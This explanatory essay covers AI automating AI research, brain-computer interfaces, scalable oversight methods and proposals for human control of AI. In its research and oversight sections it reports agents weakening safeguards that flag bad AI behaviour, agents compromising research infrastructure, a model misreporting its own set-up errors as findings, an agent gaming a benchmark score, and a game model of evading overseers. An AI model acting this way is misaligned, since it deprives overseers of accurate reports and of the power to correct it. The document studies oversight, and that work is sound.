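OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The company says people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This describes who does the work now, so it is weaker evidence about whether AI could do it than a test would be.

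The research group Epoch AI has run such a test on its own work, which includes planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. It graded AI output by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, as of November, none of six recent models met that standard on any task. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent of the required quality, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent.

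In *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of an earlier round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score of 65 percent is still a failure. Epoch would have rejected or revised any employee's work at that level, and a person must still find and fix each mistake. An output that meets two-thirds of the requirements may save much less than two-thirds of the work, especially if those were the easier ones.

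Epoch's result and OpenAI's 46 percent seem to conflict because they measure different things. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and presumably kept many that they expected an agent to fail. In September the company also used an AI system to judge success, while Epoch's staff graded by hand. Epoch's result also partly reflects its choice of tasks. Removing tasks that models can already do skews a test toward those they fail, and Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first attempt.

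The details of the failures are more informative than the scores. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who knew how such experiments go wrong would probably have suspected the set-up first. If nobody had checked, the next experiment could have built on the mistake. The models in the November round also preferred their own output to better human work, so having them grade each other's research may not solve the problem.

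Models also struggled to identify what was important. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model put so much information into the chart that it communicated little, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one. In November the models had trouble picking out the key findings of a piece of research. This kind of judgment is difficult to delegate because writing down exactly what matters in advance would already be much of the work.

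There is less evidence about choosing goals. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of it. But planning would be a small share of the output whoever did it, because a decision about what to study can fit in a sentence, while the code to study it may run to thousands of lines. Epoch's results are somewhat more useful. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run, and they tended to reuse existing ideas. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) considers people better than AI at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable. This is an expert's judgment rather than a test result, and similar judgments about mathematics have not held up well.

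These weaknesses may be temporary. Epoch now partly automates the chart-making it removed from the test, and it expects to hand other tasks to models as they meet its standard for each.

### Keeping the review or going faster

A company could also shrink the human part before AI is good enough to take it over, simply by checking less. Suppose that in the 100-hour project, the person's ten hours consist of two spent choosing the question and eight reviewing the agents' work, and that *k* is 100:

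| Review | Total hours | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| A quarter of the work | 4.9 | 20 |
| Nothing | 2.9 | 34 |

Skipping the review makes this company almost four times as fast as a competitor that keeps it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the review would have caught. If it would have caught a serious flaw in one project out of 20, skipping it saves time only if such a flaw costs less than 160 hours to put right. If the agents improve and the rate falls to one in 100, the break-even cost rises to 800 hours. (This assumes that the reviewer notices the flaws, which can't be taken for granted with work that is hard to follow.)

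So better agents make it reasonable to stop checking for ordinary mistakes, such as a bug that somebody will soon notice anyway, but not for rare, very harmful ones. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. The harm from such an error is hard to measure in hours, partly because the error makes later ones harder to detect. A company could let agents make charts without review and still have people examine every change to its monitoring systems.

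Competition puts any one company that stays slow at a disadvantage. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. At about the same time, OpenAI published its account of how AI was speeding up its research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) notes a similar contrast between Anthropic's pace and chief executive Dario Amodei's calls to slow down.

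OpenAI has slowed some work for safety reasons. In the summer of 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments. The following week, the affected research used 59 percent less computing power on Astra-class models, but researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. The restriction gave people more control over the riskiest model but barely changed the total amount of this research.

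Slow review can also come too late to be very useful. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. By then the models were almost four months old. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old rate, they would have made as much progress in that time as they previously made in more than seven months. Careful evaluation may also be getting slower, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

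## Brain implants and the proposal to merge with AI

AI companies can make their agents faster, but people still read, decide and type at human speed. Elon Musk wants a faster connection between person and machine, and has called this the long-term purpose of Neuralink, the brain implant company he co-founded. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes his 2018 remark that people have "a bandwidth problem" because communicating through fingers is too slow. In his view, a high-bandwidth link to the brain would let them be "symbiotic with AI". Licklider used the same word in 1960 for a partnership that he expected to end, whereas Musk hopes to prolong it.

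Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that merging with AI was probably the best case for people. He expected conflict between two species that both want to dominate the planet, and thought merging would put humans and AI on the same team. Merging, as he described it, could mean putting electrodes in the brain or forming a very close friendship with a chatbot.

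Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million from OpenAI and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* describes the company's technology as non-invasive and still in early research. OpenAI justifies its investment in *Investing in Merge Labs* by saying that technology becomes more powerful and useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors expect AI so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

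The proposal depends on the empirical claim that people already think much faster than they can type, speak or read. If they don't, a faster link between brain and computer would not help them keep up with AI.

### From electrodes to words

The best-documented implant belongs to Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how it works:

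1. Four arrays of 64 electrodes sit in the part of Harrell's brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to speak, they pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons, and wires carry the signals to computers on a cart.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts the signals into a probability for each of the sounds of English.
3. A language model finds the most likely sequence of words, using a vocabulary of 125,000. If the sounds fit both "ice cream" and "I scream", it chooses the one that suits the sentence.
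4. The words appear on a screen, and a synthesizer can read them out in a copy of Harrell's former voice.

Other decoders let him move a cursor and click by imagining hand movements. So the implant can read his attempts to move, but not whatever he is thinking.

Over almost two years Harrell used the system for more than 3,800 hours, mostly without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the latest decoder got over 99 percent of the words right. In everyday use, Harrell rated 53 percent of his sentences as exactly right and 26 percent as mostly right, and corrected another 13 percent himself. The remaining 8 percent were wrong.

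Neuralink announced its first speech results on October 28, 2026. In the first week, one participant reached 75 words a minute, with errors in 5.8 percent of words. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) points out that the company has not said whether 75 was the average or the peak, or whether it chose the text in advance. According to the same article, a team at the University of California, San Francisco reached 78 words a minute in 2023, and one at Stanford reached 62 that year, with errors in 23.8 percent of words. Accuracy has therefore improved much more than speed since then.

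These trials are small and enroll people who have lost the ability to speak or move. Neuralink's speech trial plans to enroll about six people and mainly measures safety, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). By January 2026, 21 people had used Neuralink's implants. Some typed by imagining finger movements, at up to 40 words a minute according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the fastest user of a similar implant typed with errors in 1.6 percent of words. In September, Paradromics (2026) announced that the first user of its speech implant had chosen her own words in a phone call with her grandchildren.

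For comparison, The New York Times (2024) gives the average typing speed of 168,000 volunteers, and Zheng and Meister give figures for an advanced typist and for a narrator whom listeners can follow comfortably.

| | Words per minute |
| --- | --- |
| Typing implant, Brown University | up to 22 |
| Typing implant, Neuralink | up to 40 |
| Average typist | 51 |
| Speech implant, Harrell's daily average | 56 |
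| Speech implant, Neuralink | 75 |
| Advanced typist | 120 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 |

This is an enormous gain for Harrell, because few people could understand his speech. Someone who can talk would communicate more slowly with any of these implants than by speaking. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, which would let a healthy person talk to a computer silently, but no faster than aloud.

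### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that a faster brain implant would be little use. They estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second in a wide range of tasks. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 10 bits can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities.

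In one example, an advanced typist copies text at 120 words a minute, or two a second. With five characters to a word, that is ten characters a second. A character chosen at random from 26 letters and a space would carry nearly 5 bits, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit on average. (After "th", the next letter is often "e".) The typist's rate is therefore

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

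The force of each keystroke doesn't count, since it doesn't change the text.

Zheng and Meister tested whether the typist's fingers set the limit, as Musk would say, by looking for tasks in which people take in information without moving much. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In a recent world record, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. The color-sensitive cells in a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, over 100 million times the competitor's rate.

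By the typing formula, Neuralink's 75 words a minute carries about 6 bits per second, and its target of 140 would carry about 12. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead, and if they are right, there isn't much more to transmit. A perfect implant would save at most one minute for someone who thinks for five minutes and then dictates a request for one minute.

The figure of 10 is approximate. Zheng and Meister list estimates from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to as much as 50 for recognizing objects. They put listening to a narrator at 13, but also list a study that put speech at 39, probably because its method accounted for less of the predictability of language. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives only 3 to 4 for the ability to select which information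 to process. But even 50 would be just five times the typist's rate, and if 39 is right for speech, people can reach most of that rate by talking.

Critics object that the estimate ignores most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious signals that keep people upright. But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for keeping up with AI.

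Matt Angle of Paradromics, which sells high-capacity brain implants and argues for their use, calculates that basic posture alone takes about 465 bits per second. His estimate, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, counts 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, updated ten times a second. It assumes that every group can take any position at any moment, so it measures how much data is needed to describe a moving body rather than how much the person decides.

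Angle's better argument is that people who have lost their sight want to see their children's faces, and a spoken description is no substitute for that experience. He also explains why a slow thinker may still need a high-capacity implant, just as a speed camera has to take a sharp picture to read a license plate number of only a few characters. These are good reasons to put more electrodes in implants for people who are blind or paralyzed, but they don't suggest that the extra electrodes would make anyone think faster.

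A more serious gap in the evidence is that every measurement depends on something a person does, even if only reciting from memory. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) accepts that people might have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never shows in behavior, and calls its size an open empirical question.

Several words may be active in the brain before someone settles on one, and people often prepare an action and then cancel it. An implant that transmitted the whole stream would attribute to people things they had never decided to say. Jiang argues that the person must therefore select or confirm what goes out, which takes conscious attention. Harrell already does some of this when he corrects his sentences.

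The limit seems to come partly from people following only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the reason is "a deep mystery". A device that let someone think a thousand thoughts at once would have to do far more than transfer data faster between brain and computer, and none of the implants in these trials is designed to do that.

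### What eyes and hands already provide

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related argument about information going into the brain. He says the retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specializes in interpreting them. He argues that sending more would do little for thinking or learning unless the brain also became better at making sense of it. Almost the whole brain is involved in that work, so an implant that took it over would amount to a general AI. Bostrom adds that a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a computer outside the body, without the risk of infection or bleeding.

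Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Landymore reports that its write-up is about 60,000 pages long. At two minutes a page, a mathematician would need 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, to read it. Even if an implant could deliver every page to the brain in a second, the mathematician would still have to work out why each step follows.

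Defenders of implants can reply that the medical objection becomes much weaker if Merge Labs can build a device that needs no surgery, though such a device would not answer the objection about understanding. Bostrom considers the possibility that the brain could learn to use a new connection over time, so that engineers wouldn't have to know how the brain represents ideas. He answers that a brain able to find patterns in an unfamiliar signal could find them just as well on a screen. This seems right for ordinary information, but it would not apply to an implant that worked directly on something the senses can't reach, such as how firmly the brain stores a memory.

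Some enthusiasts hope to load whole skills into the brain. Jiang doubts this would work for physical skills, because a pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's own hands, muscles and years of practice, and would not fit another person's. Stimulation might still help someone learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could transfer purely factual knowledge.

### When the machine does nearly all the thinking

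A person with an implant could seem to communicate much faster if the AI supplied more of the content. Harrell's language model already helps to choose his words. A more capable one could turn "tell Anna no, kindly" into a 200-word letter. If the person took four seconds to give that instruction, the system would be writing at 3,000 words a minute, but the person would have supplied only four words. Angle warns of a similar trade-off in movement, where people lose some of their agency when they hand most of the control to an AI copilot.

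At the extreme, a person forms a question and the AI's answer arrives in their mind so smoothly that it feels like remembering. The AI would then greatly augment the person's thinking, even though the person might contribute nothing. One could object that assessing the person's contribution apart from the AI's wrongly treats the AI as separate from the person.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that some tools count as part of the mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and writes everything in. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. They see no reason to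 exclude a process from thinking because it happens outside the head if it would count as thinking inside it.

Clark and Chalmers don't count every tool as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, although they are unsure whether this condition is necessary.

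None of these conditions requires surgery. If the argument is sound, a phone could also become part of someone's mind, and Altman is right that people can merge with AI without electrodes.

The AI in the extreme example is always present, easy to consult and trusted, but the person has never considered or accepted its answers before. Unlike in Otto's case, automatically accepting the answers also means that the person will be right exactly as often as the AI is. So the trust that helps make the AI part of the person's mind also keeps the rest of that mind from making the answers more accurate.

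Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. A mathematician may depend on a pencil to do a calculation, but the pencil isn't thinking. Clark has replied that a single neuron isn't thinking either, and that what matters is what the whole system does.

That is a reasonable defense of Otto's notebook, which does nothing without Otto, but it is less convincing for an AI that would reach the same answer without being connected to anyone. Such an AI is more like a brilliant adviser. A king who always follows one may rule very well without being brilliant himself. Similarly, the person with the implant knows more and can get more done, but the AI works out the answers in their place. They would gain something more lasting if they understood the answers well enough to use them with the link switched off.

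The person might still choose the goals, and a slow channel is little obstacle to that, since asking for a cure for a disease takes only a few words. Musk and Altman also hope that merging would keep AI acting in people's interests. A faster link doesn't ensure this by itself, because whether the AI acts on a person's wishes depends on how its developers trained it. If they trained it badly, a link that also carried signals into the brain would give the AI a more direct way to influence the person.

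## Using AI to help people oversee stronger AI

Whether an AI acts on people's wishes depends on its training, which developers base partly on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those rated highly. If the raters approve flawed work because it looks good, the model learns to produce more of it.

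Raters are more likely to make this mistake with work they could not have done themselves. A mathematician can run a long proof through a proof checker, but no such program exists for a plan to reorganize a hospital. The managers who must approve it can't redo the AI's analysis, and if they wait to see how the plan turns out, patients may suffer in the meantime.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are. Most of these methods depend on the hope that checking work is easier than doing it, at least with help. For example, someone who couldn't draft a lease may still see that clause 14 contradicts clause 3 once somebody points it out. The help usually comes from another AI, so the person also has to decide how much to trust that AI.

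People need to oversee an AI because they don't know whether it is reliable enough for them to accept its answers unchecked. An overseer's average accuracy therefore matters less than how many of the AI's mistakes they catch and how many of its right answers they reject.

### Two AIs argue and a person decides

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate. Two equally capable AIs defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to look for the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to find it. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honest debaters will tend to win, and rewarding the winners will train AI to be honest.

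Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. But in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues reported that debate did not consistently help AI judges that could see everything the debaters saw. Some of the benefit in the 2023 study may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages the judge could not read. The problem is different when the judge is less capable than the debaters, because the judge may have all the evidence and still not understand it.

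In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people without hiding any text from them. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerned whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. In the debate group, each participant chose a statement, read a debate about it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each. Another group heard from a single AI adviser that the researchers had told to argue for one of the statements, true or false.

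| | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate is statistically significant, unlike the small decline with a single adviser. But the debate group started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The percentages imply that the group had about 92 people, which would put the 95 percent confidence interval for its final score at roughly 47 to 68 percent. So this is decent evidence that debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that people can pick the honest side more often than they would by guessing.

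Combining several judges' answers seems to help. When Carro and colleagues pooled participants' answers by vote, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65.3 percent of the time after the debate. Letting participants discuss the debate added nothing. When individual judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of judgments were that confident. A company could act on the confident verdicts and examine the other cases more closely.

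In the same study, several AI models, all weaker than the debaters by standard benchmarks, answered the questions without reading any debate. GPT-5.2 got 85 percent right and Gemini 3 Flash got 93 percent. People would have done far better by copying either model's answers than by judging the debates. However, the models may have learned these facts in training, so the experiment doesn't test questions that only the strongest system can answer. Reading the debates didn't reliably make the AI models more accurate. GPT-5.2 rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

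### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used only AI judges, but its results help explain why debate works in some cases and not others. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave its reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also evaluated solutions using only the proposer's input.

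The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from judges approving wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving a wrong solution is the more harmful mistake in training because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

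In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. For example, a critic can name an input on which a computer program fails, and the judge can work through that input. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found no measurable benefit from further rounds of argument after the first critique.

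As AI improves, it should become easier to find a critic that is better than the judge. But people's ability stays the same, so they may find the critic's claims harder to check. How hard depends greatly on the task. A person can confirm that a program crashes on a particular input even if a far more capable system wrote both the program and the critique. If the critic objects that nurses will resist the hospital plan, the managers have little to check and may have to trust the critic. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to problems of this sort.

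### A weak teacher and a strong student

Weak-to-strong training applies at a later stage, when people have already given imperfect judgments and developers want to train a more capable model on them. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced an experiment on this in 2023 that uses a small model in place of people. The small model labels examples, and a larger model trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. Researchers then test whether the larger model outperforms the small one.

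They report the share of the performance gap that the training recovered:

share recovered = (result − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. For example, the weak teacher might score 60 and the ceiling might be 90. If the strong model scores 75 after training on the teacher's labels, it has closed 15 of the 30 points between them, so the share is 0.5. A share of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a share of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

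A student can outperform its teacher because it already knows a good deal about the task and needs the labels mainly to learn what kind of answer the teacher wants. If the teacher's mistakes are random, they form no pattern for the student to learn. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If human raters always prefer the longer of two answers, a capable student can learn that preference too.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better training methods. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97. In the example above, the student would have reached about 67 with the researchers' best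 method and about 89 with the agents' best method.

That method also worked on new tasks, with a share of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was half a point, which could easily be chance. They think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

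A more basic difficulty is that nobody can calculate the share recovered without correct answers. In this experiment, a server held those answers and returned the agents' scores whenever they asked. There would be no such server for work that no person can judge, so people would have to choose a method without knowing how well it had worked.

Even with a clear score, people had to watch how the agents obtained it. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the same study, describes an agent that found the most common answer to each math problem was usually right. It ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry. Anthropic worries that future agents could produce "alien science", ideas too hard for people to verify. People might then be unable to evaluate the methods meant to help them judge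 AI.

### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a game between a Guard that does the checking and a usually more capable Houdini that tries to get past it. The standard Elo formula converts the difference in their ratings into the Guard's chance of winning.

Each AI model has a rating for general ability, taken from a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini. The researchers assume that a model below some level of general ability can't play the game. Above that level, skill rises steadily with ability until play can't get any better, as with two experts at tic-tac-toe. If the Guard's skill rises faster with general ability than the Houdini's, oversight gets easier as both become more capable.

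Engels and colleagues studied debate as one of four games, with the judge as the Guard. More capable judges did better on questions about common misconceptions, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge, presumably because each faced an equally capable opponent. Engels and colleagues consider these results promising.

The estimated success rates were much less encouraging. When the strongest system was 400 Elo points above the original overseer in general ability, the success rate in debate was 51.7 percent, while a judge who guesses would get 50. As the gap grows, the rate in debate falls toward 50, so the judge's verdict carries almost no information. In the other three games, where guessing almost never wins, success at the same gap was 13.5 percent in Mafia, a party game about identifying a secret killer, and about 10 percent in the other two.

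These estimates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted overseer checks a slightly stronger AI, which then oversees the next, rather than judging the strongest system directly. Every step has to succeed. The formula shows when this helps. Suppose the gap between the first overseer and the strongest system is 1,200 points, and skill in both roles rises one point for each point of general ability. In one version of the game, the overseer has an 800-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and in the other it has none.

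| Steps | Gap at each step | Success with the advantage | Success without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,200 | 9% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 600 | 58% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 400 | 75% | 0.08% |
| 7 | 171 | 83% | 0.01% |

Nested oversight depends on finding tasks in which checking is much easier than deceiving the checker. When the checker has this advantage, small steps turn near-certain failure into probable success. Beyond seven steps, the chance of success falls again because each extra step is another opportunity to fail. Without the advantage, extra steps only reduce the chance of success.

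The calculation also assumes that any AI that passes its check becomes a trustworthy overseer, and that errors at one step don't affect the next. In practice, an AI with an undetected flaw might pass it on. No people played in these games, and the models acted deceptively only because the researchers told them to, so the percentages are rough even for the models of early 2025. But a chain that started with a person would have the same structure, with the person checking only the first and weakest AI and depending on AI overseers for the rest.

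### Do people still add anything?

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could improve on an AI's answers in tasks that resemble oversight, such as checking facts, reading long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 people answered questions that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small model, had also answered. On 952 test questions, the people's majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time and the AI's was right 68.9 percent. The researchers then used each side's stated confidence to decide whose answer to accept. The best combination was right 69.3 percent of the time.

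The human contribution was 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions, which the study was far too small to distinguish from zero. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between the two answers would have scored about 78 percent. The actual method captured very little of this possible gain because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception tasks, confidence predicted which answers were right no better than a coin toss.

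Xu and colleagues also tried helping people directly. For questions on which the AI was least confident, they showed participants its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's own 37.7, mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions. They improved by 17 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by a statistically insignificant 5 points on those it had got wrong, so the help made them more accurate without clearly making them better at catching the AI's errors.

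In another version, the AI broke each question into subtasks and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This helped with some research questions, but not with detecting deception. When the question was about a gardening conversation in which an AI might have been behaving suspiciously, the subtasks were about the gardening advice, so the people answering them never got to consider whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive.

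In October 2026, a team with some of the same members followed this up with a larger study of safety-related tasks, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, in tasks that included spotting lies and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 percent of the time. The scores are close partly because the researchers chose tasks that were difficult for AI, so this result isn't evidence that people keep up with AI in general.

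But people and the AI made different mistakes. Always picking whichever answer was right would have scored 78.0 percent. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini overlapped more with each other than with people's errors, which suggests that a person can offer something a second AI can't.

The researchers then gave people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people were right on different items. These are shares of all the items, calculated from the published rates:

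| | Without help | With Sonnet's suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People right, AI right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| People right, AI wrong | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| People right in total | 62.5% | 61.7% |

People's accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. Breaking the task into parts with Gemini's help raised people's overall accuracy to 64.5 percent, but it lowered their accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong by a similar amount. With either kind of help, people also recognized fewer of the unsafe plans in one set of detailed plans for agents. An organization that looked only at overall accuracy would have seen little change or an improvement, while losing around 40 percent of the corrections it wanted people to make.

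In the lie-detection task, some people chose from a list of Sonnet's candidate answers. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, they picked the right one 11 percent of the time. Choosing at random would have been right at least a third of the time, so the wrong answers Sonnet ranked first must have been persuasive to people too.

These comparisons are not from a randomized trial, and Shi and colleagues don't claim that the help caused the differences. Still, the pattern appeared with two kinds of help and two AI models. The researchers conclude that assistance "must make errors more detectable and preserve the resulting corrections", a standard that neither kind of help met.

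### Extending oversight or trusting the assistant

Optimists about scalable oversight expect AI assistance to extend what a person can judge, one step at a time. An AI critic points out a flaw the person would have missed, the person confirms it, and better training then produces an AI that can help with something harder. There is evidence for this view: critics gave weak judges something to check, and people became more accurate after a debate but not after hearing a single adviser.

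The pessimistic view is that the person gradually shifts from judging the work to judging the assistant, then stops judging the assistant too because it is nearly always right. The person then adds no check, whatever their formal role. The work may still get a good review if the assistant is reliable, but one AI is then overseeing another, and somebody else has to establish that the overseer can be trusted. The results of Shi and colleagues seem closer to this pessimistic view.

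Average scores can't settle the disagreement. If an assistant is right in 90 cases out of 100, two people who use it could both score 90 in different ways. One agrees with it every time, so catches none of its ten mistakes. The other catches five of the mistakes but wrongly overrules five correct answers. Only the second person is overseeing the assistant, and the difference shows up only if the cases the assistant got wrong are counted separately.

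An experiment could randomly assign people to work with or without an assistant on cases whose answers the researchers know, including some where the assistant is wrong. If the assistant extends people's oversight, they should catch more errors with it than without it, including errors that the assistant shares or introduces. If people are merely trusting the assistant, their answers will follow its answers whether it is right or wrong. Repeating the experiment with the same people and progressively stronger AI would show how far the AI's ability can exceed theirs before the assistant no longer helps them catch more errors.

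Suitable test cases are hard to find, because the AI has to be better than the participants while the researchers still know who is right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise an AI that is better than they are at some task, and experts who are better than the AI grade the outcome. This stops working once the AI surpasses the experts. Mathematics now allows a harder test. Researchers could ask people to judge an AI's informal arguments for difficult theorems, some sound and some subtly broken, and compare their judgments with a proof checker's hidden verdicts. Success might not carry over to judging hospital plans, but failure would be a bad sign, since mathematical arguments are unusually easy to check step by step.

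Researchers can also design AI assistance so that people have less opportunity to defer to it. Rishub Jain and colleagues found that people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had gathered but not its verdict. Asking people for their own answer first might also help. Both approaches take time and leave people with the hard part of the judgment, which they may be unable to do if the AI is far more capable than they are. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

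## Rules and proposals to keep people in charge

Even with an assistant's help, people often can't judge the work of a stronger AI. To keep people in charge anyway, lawmakers and AI companies have mainly proposed requiring a person to take part in decisions and limiting how far AI may exceed human ability.

Supporters of both want "human control", but they don't always mean the same thing by it. Suppose a bank uses an AI to decide who gets a loan. Human control could mean any of the following:

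- **Approving each decision.** A loan officer looks at every application and can reject the AI's recommendation.
- **Setting goals and limits.** Managers tell the AI what to aim for and what it must never do, such as lend more than $50,000 without a guarantee. Nobody reviews individual loans.
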